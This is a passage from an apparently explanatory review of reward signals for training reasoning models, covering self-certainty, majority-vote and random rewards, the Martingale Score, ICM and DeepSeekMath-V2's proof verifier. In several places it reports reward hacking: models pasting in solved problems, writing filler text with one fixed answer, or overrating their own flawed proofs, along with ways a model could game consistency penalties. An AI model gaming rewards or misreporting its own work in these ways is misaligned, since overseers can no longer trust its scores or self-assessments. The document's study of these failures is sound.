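Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that the gated reward has the same optimal policies as the answer check, meaning that the same behaviour earns the most reward under both. This can't be right as stated, because a model that always wrote the poor correct trace would be optimal under the answer check, but under the gated reward it would earn 0.82 when it could earn 0.98. The proof relies on a known result about bonuses that cancel out over a whole response, and this bonus doesn't cancel.

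Any correct trace gets a higher reward than any wrong one, but training might still sacrifice some accuracy for better scores. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time with an average sigmoid of 0.5, and another is right 75% of the time with an average of 0.9. The first gets an average reward of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and the second gets 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735, so training would favour the less accurate model.

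### Results of the training

Nothing like that seems to have happened with a = 0.2. The gated reward beat the answer check alone for all three models, by 2.0 to 3.9 points:

| | Untrained | Answer check | With ReasonFlux | With TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science and general | 10.4 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 14.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science and general | 20.3 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
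| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 34.5 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and general | 22.2 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 16.3 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

Zhang and colleagues replaced TRM with ReasonFlux, a process reward model, in the same formula. ReasonFlux also beat the answer check every time, though usually by less than TRM did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the formula, which lets the model learn from groups in which every answer is correct. Testing the formula with a simple preference for short traces would help show what TRM adds.

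These gains are still better evidence than most quality scores have, because they are gains in accuracy on benchmarks that played no part in the reward, and they hold across three models and two kinds of task. However, training lasted only 300 steps, which is too short to show much about what a model would learn to exploit over a longer run.

It is less certain whether the reasoning itself improved. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare traces from the trained models, and with ties excluded, it preferred those from models trained with TRM. But TRM had been trained on this judge's preferences, on the same four dimensions, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked as intended.

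The paper prints a few of these traces in full, including two for the same geometry problem. The task is to find the area of a triangle with a corner at a point G, given the distances from G to two points on a line. The model trained with TRM assigns coordinates to G, solves two equations and gets the correct answer, 468. The model trained with ReasonFlux first assumes that G lies on the line, runs into contradictions, and writes down the right equations without solving them. It then writes that the height "is found to be 24 by solving the equations" and also arrives at 468. Zhang and colleagues criticize the second trace for its false start and its repetition, but they don't mention that it never derives the height.

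## Rewarding confidence, and the random-reward control

SophiaVL-R1 and the Thinking Reward Model both rely on a trained grader and an answer key. The simplest rewards need neither, because they are computed from the outputs of the model being trained. Some reward the model for being certain of what it writes, and others for reaching the same answer each time it attempts a question. Both kinds can raise benchmark scores within a few dozen training steps. For some models, random rewards can do the same, so a rise in accuracy is much weaker evidence that a quality score works than it seems.

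### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which runs GRPO with a score called self-certainty in place of the answer check. Before a language model writes each word, it gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, and takes the average over the whole trace:

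self-certainty = average of KL(U ‖ p) over all words in the trace

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

Here V is the vocabulary size, pⱼ is the probability of the j-th word in the vocabulary, and U is the uniform distribution, in which every word is equally likely. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, and a model working on the pencil problem has just written "3 × 8 =".

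| Next word | Confident model | Hesitant model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 26 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| KL(U ‖ p) | 2.08 | 0.12 |

For the hesitant model, multiplying each probability by 4 gives 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Their logarithms add up to −0.49, and dividing by −4 gives a score of 0.12. A model that gave all four words a probability of 0.25 would score 0. A model that gave "26" a probability of 0.97 would score 2.08, the same as the model that is confident of the right answer.

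(The confidence component of DRM uses only the probabilities of the words the model actually wrote. Neither score considers whether a model's beliefs change sensibly as it reasons, which the Martingale Score tries to measure.)

### Intuitor against answer-based training

Zhao and colleagues trained models on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set and compared Intuitor with an answer-based reward. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

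| | MATH500, untrained | Answer-based | Intuitor | LiveCodeBench, untrained | Answer-based | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
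| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Intuitor, whose reward never uses a correct answer, comes within 3 points of answer-based training on MATH500 for every model. The paper emphasizes how well the training carries over from maths to programming, but on LiveCodeBench this advantage is clear only for the two smallest models.

Some of the gains have little to do with maths. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 0.2% of GSM8K's grade-school problems because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training with Intuitor raised this to 71.1%, presumably mostly by getting the model to respond properly.

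The gains also came early. After 10 training steps with Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500. By the end of the 58-step run, its scores had fallen slightly, to 79.2% and 61.2%. With answer-based training, the model's scores rose over the same period, from 75.8% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 59.6% to 63.6% on MATH500.

Zhao and colleagues also tried computing self-certainty with a frozen copy of the untrained model. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its response, and its accuracy collapsed. Computing the score with the current model avoided this in their runs. But the larger models still needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more traces per question before training was stable. A developer with no answer key would have trouble knowing which settings worked.

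### Rewarding agreement

A reward can also use agreement among samples instead of certainty. *TTRL* (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, 2025) samples several answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every trace that reaches it. If 9 of 16 traces for the pencil problem end in 14, those nine get the reward, including any lucky ones, but if 9 end in 19, the traces that misread the problem get it. The model trains on the test questions without their answers. According to *TTRL*, the model can become more accurate than the majority vote it learned from, and close in accuracy to a model trained on the same questions with correct answers. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, and it works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

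### Rising confidence and falling accuracy

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward for much longer. At first, its accuracy on unseen competition problems rose about as fast as it did when the reward used correct answers, and it roughly doubled by its peak. With DAPO, the hardest of the three training sets, accuracy peaked after around 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

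Sometimes training corrupts a model's final answers but leaves its reasoning intact. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel but again answered 0, and both traces received the full reward.

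Certainty rewards have a similar problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested self-certainty and two related scores on three Qwen models. Accuracy generally improved for about 20 steps, then declined, eventually to below its starting point. They also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format:

| | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 |
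|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

A grader that requires the right format would see an improvement of 28 problems by step 20, but the model wasn't solving any more problems than before. (The paper gives the last total as 235, which seems to be the number of wrong answers.)

Words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 steps. A model is often unsure what comes next when it writes these words, so rewarding certainty discourages both the words and the corrections they tend to introduce.

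Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found self-certainty stable over two passes through the same training problems, also with Qwen2.5-3B. They describe the method as sensitive to its settings, which may explain the disagreement.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of TTRL's developers, reports the same rise and fall with every certainty and agreement reward tested. It attributes this pattern to the way all these rewards "sharpen" the model, making the answers it already prefers more likely. This helps when the preferred answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

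As a simplified example, take two questions with two possible answers each. The model gives its preferred answer 60% of the time on both, but that answer is right only for question A. If each round of training doubles the odds of the preferred answer, the percentages are:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the preferred answer | 60 | 75 | 86 | 92 |
| Accuracy on question A | 60 | 75 | 86 | 92 |
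| Accuracy on question B | 40 | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| Average accuracy | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The model becomes far more confident without becoming more accurate. If more questions were like A than like B, average accuracy would rise, but only until the model always gave its preferred answers.

A model can collapse into answering 0 to everything, which sharpening each question separately doesn't explain. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces this collapse to how training on one problem shifts the model's answers to others. Removing the shared part of these shifts prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This fits He and colleagues' finding that training on small datasets is much safer.

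Several remedies delay the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues had some success using fixed majority labels from the untrained model, and training on only the easiest third of the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that performance fell sharply when three Qwen models were trained with plain majority voting, and made training more stable by also using answers to a rephrased version of each question. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses self-certainty selectively instead of rewarding its average. The most obvious remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks, but this requires some questions with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of the DAPO problems was enough.

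A developer cannot tell from any of this which majorities are wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error in majority labels. A small sample can miss the model's most common answer, and drawing more samples would fix that. The most common answer can also be wrong, which they conclude is generally impossible to detect without outside information.

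### Rewards that carry no information

Qwen2.5-Math was the one exception to the rise and fall in *No Free Lunch*, and kept improving throughout training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that this family of models improves under almost any reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems for 300 steps with GRPO, changing only the rule for earning a reward of 1 between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

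| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, the team kept only problems where the majority vote was wrong and rewarded that wrong answer. The random reward did not depend on the response, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

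Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with incorrect labels. On the Llama and OLMo models, random and incorrect rewards nearly always had little effect on accuracy or lowered it. The team also tested TTRL on all ten models and found much the same pattern, with strong gains for Qwen and often none for the others.

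The results also depend on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of all these models, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed its accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Why noise can raise accuracy

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an unusual habit. In 65% of its MATH500 responses, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

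Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the gain.

Encouraging the habit directly also works. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code explains only part of the gain from training. The format reward stopped helping when the team withheld it from responses that contained Python, but the incorrect reward still worked on MATH500. They suggest that training also reduced bad habits, such as repetition.

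Random rewards favour no response over another on average, so it's surprising that they push a model in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change a word's probability. The limit is typically 20%. Once a probability has risen by that much, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, and it does the reverse after a fall of the same size.

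A word with a probability of 0.90 can never reach the upper clipping limit, a 20% rise, because that would take its probability to 1.08, above the maximum of 1. Only the lower limit, which protects it against falling, can affect it. A word with a probability of 0.02 can reach both limits. Random pushes would otherwise cancel out, so the net effect of clipping is to favour words the model already considered likely. For Qwen2.5-Math, these include the start of a Python solution. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although individual runs sometimes improved or got worse by chance.

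The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as the explanation, but Chen and colleagues dispute this in the later *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026). They agree that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but find that this isn't enough to improve accuracy.

Another possibility is that the model had seen the test questions before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a study in which models were given the first 60% of the text of MATH500 problems and had to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B succeeded on 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 3.8%. In the same study, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the models hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues argue that memory can't explain everything either, because random rewards can also help without contamination. The review leaves the question open because the studies used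 different prompts, models and clipping settings.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the prompt also matters. A version of OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. The results differed sharply between the two prompts, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt may bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce.

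### Testing a quality score against noise

Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by only 7.7 points more than rewarding answers at random. A 20-point gain for this model from a quality score would therefore not be evidence that the score measures quality. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new reward on several model families and comparing it with random and format rewards.

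An even closer comparison computes the quality scores as usual, then shuffles them among each question's traces. If the sound, lucky and misread pencil traces score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the shuffled run assigns those three scores to them at random. GRPO then produces advantages of the same size, so only the link between score and trace is missing. Only the improvement beyond what the shuffled run achieves can be attributed to the quality score.

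Some of the methods covered so far have faced a test of this kind:

- Intuitor passes on Qwen2.5-3B, where Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards badly damaged the model. Its gains on Llama and OLMo also count in its favour.
- DRM does well, since Llama improved far more with the preference pairs it chose than with random pairs.
- SophiaVL-R1's untrained grader was a partial control. The trained grader clearly beat it, but on only one model.
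- The Thinking Reward Model's gains on Qwen2.5-Math are hard to interpret without a shuffled control. Its gains on Llama-3.1-8B are more convincing.

A score should at least outperform a random reward, but it can do that by rewarding a tidy format or a convenient length. Intuitor may be an example, because much of the early gain in *No Free Lunch* came from formatting. Comparing Intuitor with a reward for format alone would show how much of its improvement came from anything else.

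## The Martingale Score: testing how beliefs change during reasoning

Confidence rewards depend on how certain a model is, regardless of how it became certain. Probability theory has a rule for how beliefs should change: a rational reasoner can't predict which way it will next change its mind. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this rule into a measure of written reasoning that needs no answer key.

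### Why the average change should be zero

Suppose a forecaster thinks a bill has a 60% chance of becoming law. A committee votes on it tomorrow, and she gives the committee a 50% chance of approving it. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 90%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 30%. On average, then, her estimate after the vote will be:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

This equals her estimate today, and it has to. The law of total probability splits the bill's chances into two routes:

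P(law) = P(approval) × P(law | approval) + P(rejection) × P(law | rejection)

The left side is what she believes today. The right side is the average of what she might believe tomorrow, with each possibility weighted by how likely she thinks it is. Subtracting today's belief from both sides gives the martingale property, which holds for any number of possible outcomes:

E[change | prior = p] = 0, for every p from 0 to 1

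E means the expected value, and the prior is the belief before the change. If the forecaster expected her estimate to average 70% after the vote, she would have a reason to say 70% today.

The average change in belief must be zero, but increases and decreases need not be equally likely. Someone who is 90% sure will often become a little surer and occasionally become much less sure.

The property is a standard test of whether a reasoner follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs in light of evidence. *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applied it to how models learn from examples in their prompts.

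### From the property to a score

He and colleagues record a model's belief before and after some reasoning on many questions, then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the prior. The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of that line:

M = Σ (prior − mean prior) × (change − mean change) ÷ Σ (prior − mean prior)²

Here is the calculation for four questions. The mean prior is 0.5 and the mean change is 0.

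| Prior | Posterior | Change | Prior − mean prior | Product | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| | | | **Total** | 0.070 | 0.20 |

M is 0.07 ÷ 0.20, or 0.35. This reasoner becomes surer of whatever it already leaned towards, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means a reasoner's beliefs tend to move away from its initial lean, a sign of overreacting to new information.

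Changes in belief can be predictable even when the slope is zero. If a reasoner raised every belief by 0.1, for example, the changes would be entirely predictable, but the fitted line would be flat.

### Forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He and colleagues tested six models, all now dated: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from three sources:

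- Forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, with outcomes that became known only after the models' training data ended.
- Opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments.
- Papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model saw the abstract and reviews and decided whether to accept the paper.

The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They did this under three conditions: with no special instructions, with a "critical-thinking" prompt to consider that they might be wrong, and with a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for what they already believed.

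To measure the beliefs, the team gave GPT-4o the question and the full list of reasoning steps and had it assign a probability after each step. Other judge models and two human evaluators gave similar probabilities, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, though the humans evaluated at most 20 problems each.

The prompt instructs the judge to report its own belief, "as an independent observer", after each step. The score therefore measures how a trace changes a reader's opinion, which may differ from how the model's opinion changed. If reading almost any argument makes readers more confident, every model will look entrenched.

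The judge also sees the later steps when it fills in the earlier beliefs, and they may influence it despite the instruction to ignore them. Suppose two traces both start at 0.5, and one ends at 0.3 and the other at 0.7. A judge influenced by the endings might record the starting beliefs as 0.4 and 0.6. The slope is then 1, even though nothing at the start predicted either change. Agreement between judges wouldn't reveal this, because the other judges and the humans did the task in the same way.

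### How common entrenchment was

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. For each type of question, the table shows the average score and how many of the 18 combinations of model and prompt had a significantly positive score. Both figures were calculated from the published results.

| | Step by step: average M | Significantly positive | Debate: average M | Significantly positive |
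|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper reviews | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

(He and colleagues give 0.086 for step-by-step paper reviews, which matches the average if the minus signs on negative scores are dropped.)

These slopes are for a single reasoning step, so their effect can build up over several steps. If a slope of 0.102 compounded over ten steps, a gap of 0.2 between two priors would grow to about 0.53. With the forecasting slope of 0.037, it would grow to about 0.29.

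He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. Debate did reduce it for forecasting and, to a lesser extent, for opinions, but the average score for paper reviews was more than twice as high with debate as without it. They also found that DeepSeek R1 was less prone to entrenchment than the other models.

The prompts help check the score, since a measure of entrenchment should rise when models are told to stick to their beliefs. In step-by-step forecasting, the average score rose as expected, from 0.018 with the critical-thinking prompt to 0.031 with none and 0.062 with the prior-conforming prompt. The pattern didn't hold for the other two kinds of question. All three negative step-by-step scores were for paper reviews with the prior-conforming prompt, which should have produced the most entrenchment.

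### The link to forecasting errors

To find out whether entrenchment goes with worse predictions, He and colleagues used the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 for something that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

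The researchers compared combinations of model, prompt and reasoning technique, each covering more than 100 questions. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the mildly entrenched forecasts were worse than that and the unentrenched ones were only slightly better.

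The link is real but limited. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish it for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy a standard. They also used the size of the Martingale Score and ignored its sign. In the forecasting debates, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, so a link there can't show much about entrenchment. They say they demonstrated causality, but the prior-conforming prompt also forbids critical reflection, which could make forecasts worse in other ways.

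A positive slope doesn't always mean that the reasoning did harm. The martingale property concerns what a reasoner expects by its own lights. The Martingale Score averages over real questions, so it should come out at zero only if the first beliefs were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The four questions in the example have a slope of 0.35 either way, but the expected Brier scores depend on how often such events happen:

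| How often events like these four happen | Brier score of the priors | Brier score of the posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 0.200 | 0.206 |
| 10%, 35%, 65%, 90% | 0.165 | 0.159 |

In the first row, the priors were right and the reasoning added false confidence. In the second, the priors were too cautious and the reasoning corrected them. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the actual outcomes.

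### Using the score as a reward

He et al. suggest turning the Martingale Score into a training objective but leave this to future work. One obstacle is that the score is computed over a set of questions, while GRPO needs a reward for each trace. A single trace gives only one point, which isn't enough to fit a slope. A group of 16 traces for the same question doesn't help much, because their priors may be nearly identical.

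A developer could instead give each trace its share of the slope, (prior − mean prior) × change, and penalize large values. In the example, the trace that moves from 0.8 to 0.9 would lose reward even if it had found excellent evidence, and a move from 0.8 to 0.7 would gain reward even with no evidence. The model would learn to move its beliefs towards the mean prior.

Penalizing the slope of a whole batch wouldn't be safe either. A model that never changes its beliefs gets a perfect score, because the change is zero on every question. It could state a belief, write a page of filler and state the same belief again. He and colleagues don't discuss this case, but they propose checking whether training on the Martingale Score also improves the Brier score. That check would reveal the problem only where the outcomes are known.

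### Noise in the first reading

Errors in measuring the prior also distort the score. If the judge records a prior of 0.6 as 0.7, the prior looks 0.1 too high and the change that follows looks 0.1 too low. If it records 0.5, the errors are reversed. Either way, a prior that is too high goes with a change that is too low, which pushes the slope down. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, give the size of the effect when the errors are independent:

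measured slope = (covariance of prior and change − noise variance) ÷ (variance of priors + noise variance)

In the four-question example, the covariance is 0.0175 and the variance of the priors is 0.05. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the slope falls from 0.35 to 0.125. A perfectly rational reasoner with the same spread of priors and the same judge would get a slope of −0.17 and appear to overreact.

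He and colleagues don't mention this bias. It would make entrenchment look weaker than it is, so it doesn't undermine their main finding, but it could explain some of the slightly negative scores for forecasting debates. It would also give a model in training another way to lower its slope, by making its opening statements vague or erratic.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 first found the bias while searching for bugs, but its fix was incomplete. Akke and colleagues corrected the bias by measuring how both the current belief and the next change vary with the belief one step earlier, because the error in that earlier reading is separate from the errors in the other two. A simulated rational agent scored −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it may not work for a judge that reads the whole trace at once.

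They used the corrected score to test five newer models that chose batches of biochemical experiments and saw the results. All five overreacted to the new data and showed no sign of entrenchment. The models in *Martingale Score* received no new information as they reasoned, so the two results are compatible. Whether models become entrenched or overreact seems to depend on the task.

### Training a model to keep its beliefs steady

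Kim, Lee and colleagues (*From Drift to Coherence*, 2026) trained models on a related property. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and tracked the probability it gave to each option. These probabilities tended to drift over about the first five answers and then settle. They trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

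Drift fell sharply, but accuracy hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77% to 78% after training, depending on the setup, compared with 78% when asked directly. Calibration improved in some settings and worsened in others. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for rational updating but not sufficient, and that their method steadies a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct.

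### Internal Coherence Maximization

Another approach looks for consistency across many questions at once. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for true-or-false labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that a model can guess each one from all the others. ICM also penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct, because labelling everything the same way would otherwise score well. Models trained on the resulting labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at recognizing correct solutions to GSM8K problems, including their intermediate steps, and 90.9% against 92.0% at recognizing true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For choosing the more helpful and harmless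 of two responses, ICM's labels beat those of human annotators, 68.0% to 65.5%. The team also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which matched a version trained with human labels on average but was worse at maths and coding. ICM works only for concepts that the model already has. When the team defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because that rule was not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

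### Why consistent beliefs can be false

Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together, but many sets of beliefs that contradict each other meet this standard. For example, "the brothers got 10 pencils and Maya has 14 left" and "the brothers got 5 pencils and Maya has 19 left" are each consistent, and only the question shows which is right. A consistency check compares beliefs only with one another, so it can't detect a mistake that fits with the other beliefs.

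Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Logic requires one claim in each pair to be true. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless satisfies this rule, but so does labelling lying and cheating that way. ICM picks the first set of labels only because the model has already learned what people mean by "harmless".

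*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point mathematically. Methods like ICM get their supervision from what the model learned in its original training, so their success depends on how well that knowledge fits the task. Qiu and colleagues also found that pushing too hard for coherence could make the model settle on a narrow set of answers, much as majority-vote rewards can.

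Consistency can still be a sign of accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of related events in the stock market. In one case, a model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges of returns but 81.7% to the combined range, although the two add up to 78.3%. Someone betting at those odds could guarantee a profit, and the paper measured inconsistency by the largest such profit. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (a correlation of 0.91).

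However, the least consistent model was about 100 times worse on this measure than the most consistent one, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing such inconsistencies in training, but only alongside other signals.

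The correlation may exist because better models make fewer mistakes of every kind, so making a model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. If nine of its ten beliefs on a topic are right, the wrong one will probably clash with the rest, and removing the clash will correct it. But when nine rest on the same false assumption, the easiest way to make all ten consistent is to change the true one.

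## DeepSeekMath-V2: grading mathematical proofs

Mathematical proof has a stricter standard than consistency, because every step must follow from the premises or from earlier steps. The reasoning is also the result that the problem asks for. If a problem asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, every attempt ends with the conclusion already given in the question. A program can't grade these attempts by comparing final answers, so any reward has to depend on the argument.

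*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs without a reference solution, then used the grades to train a model to write proofs. This is the most successful case so far of rewarding reasoning directly. It is also a special case, because a proof is correct exactly when its reasoning is valid and complete. The grader therefore doesn't have to separate good reasoning from correct results, which was a major difficulty for other quality scores.

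### The scale and the verifier

A complete and rigorous proof scores 1. A proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap scores 0. A proof that cites a published theorem must also prove that theorem to get full marks.

Here are two attempts at the problem about odd numbers:

- The complete proof: "Write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even."
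- The gapped proof: "Write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2a + 1. Their sum is 2(2a + 1), which is even."

The proof with the gap uses the same a for both numbers, so it covers only the case where they are equal. Every calculation in it is correct, but it should score 0.

To build the training data, the team collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians graded a random sample. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a model, the verifier, to read a problem and a proof, list any faults and give a score. Its reward, provided it used the required format, was:

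score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier can grade a new proof without an answer key. But experts' grades served as the answer key during training, so the method still relied on human knowledge of which proofs are correct.

### Checking the checker

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier can earn the full reward for a bad review. Suppose it gives the gapped proof 0 because "the proof ignores negative numbers". The score is right, but the complaint is false, since a can be negative. A prover that tried to fix this supposed fault would leave the real gap in place.

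Shao and colleagues addressed this by training a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults a review reports are real and justify its score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's reviews, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the false complaint about negative numbers would now get no reward.

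The average quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures, so they mainly confirm that the training worked as intended.

The meta-verifier checks whether the faults a review reports are real, but not whether the review missed any. Its instructions tell it to accept a review that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalizes the verifier for missing a fault.

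### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The team found that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to declare the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the prover to write a proof followed by a review of its own work, and rewarded both. If the output has the required format, the reward is:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × review quality

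The proof score comes from the verifier, the own score from the prover, and the review quality from the meta-verifier. The table applies the formula to the two proofs, assuming the verifier grades both correctly.

| Proof | Prover's review | Proof score | Own score | Review quality | Reward |
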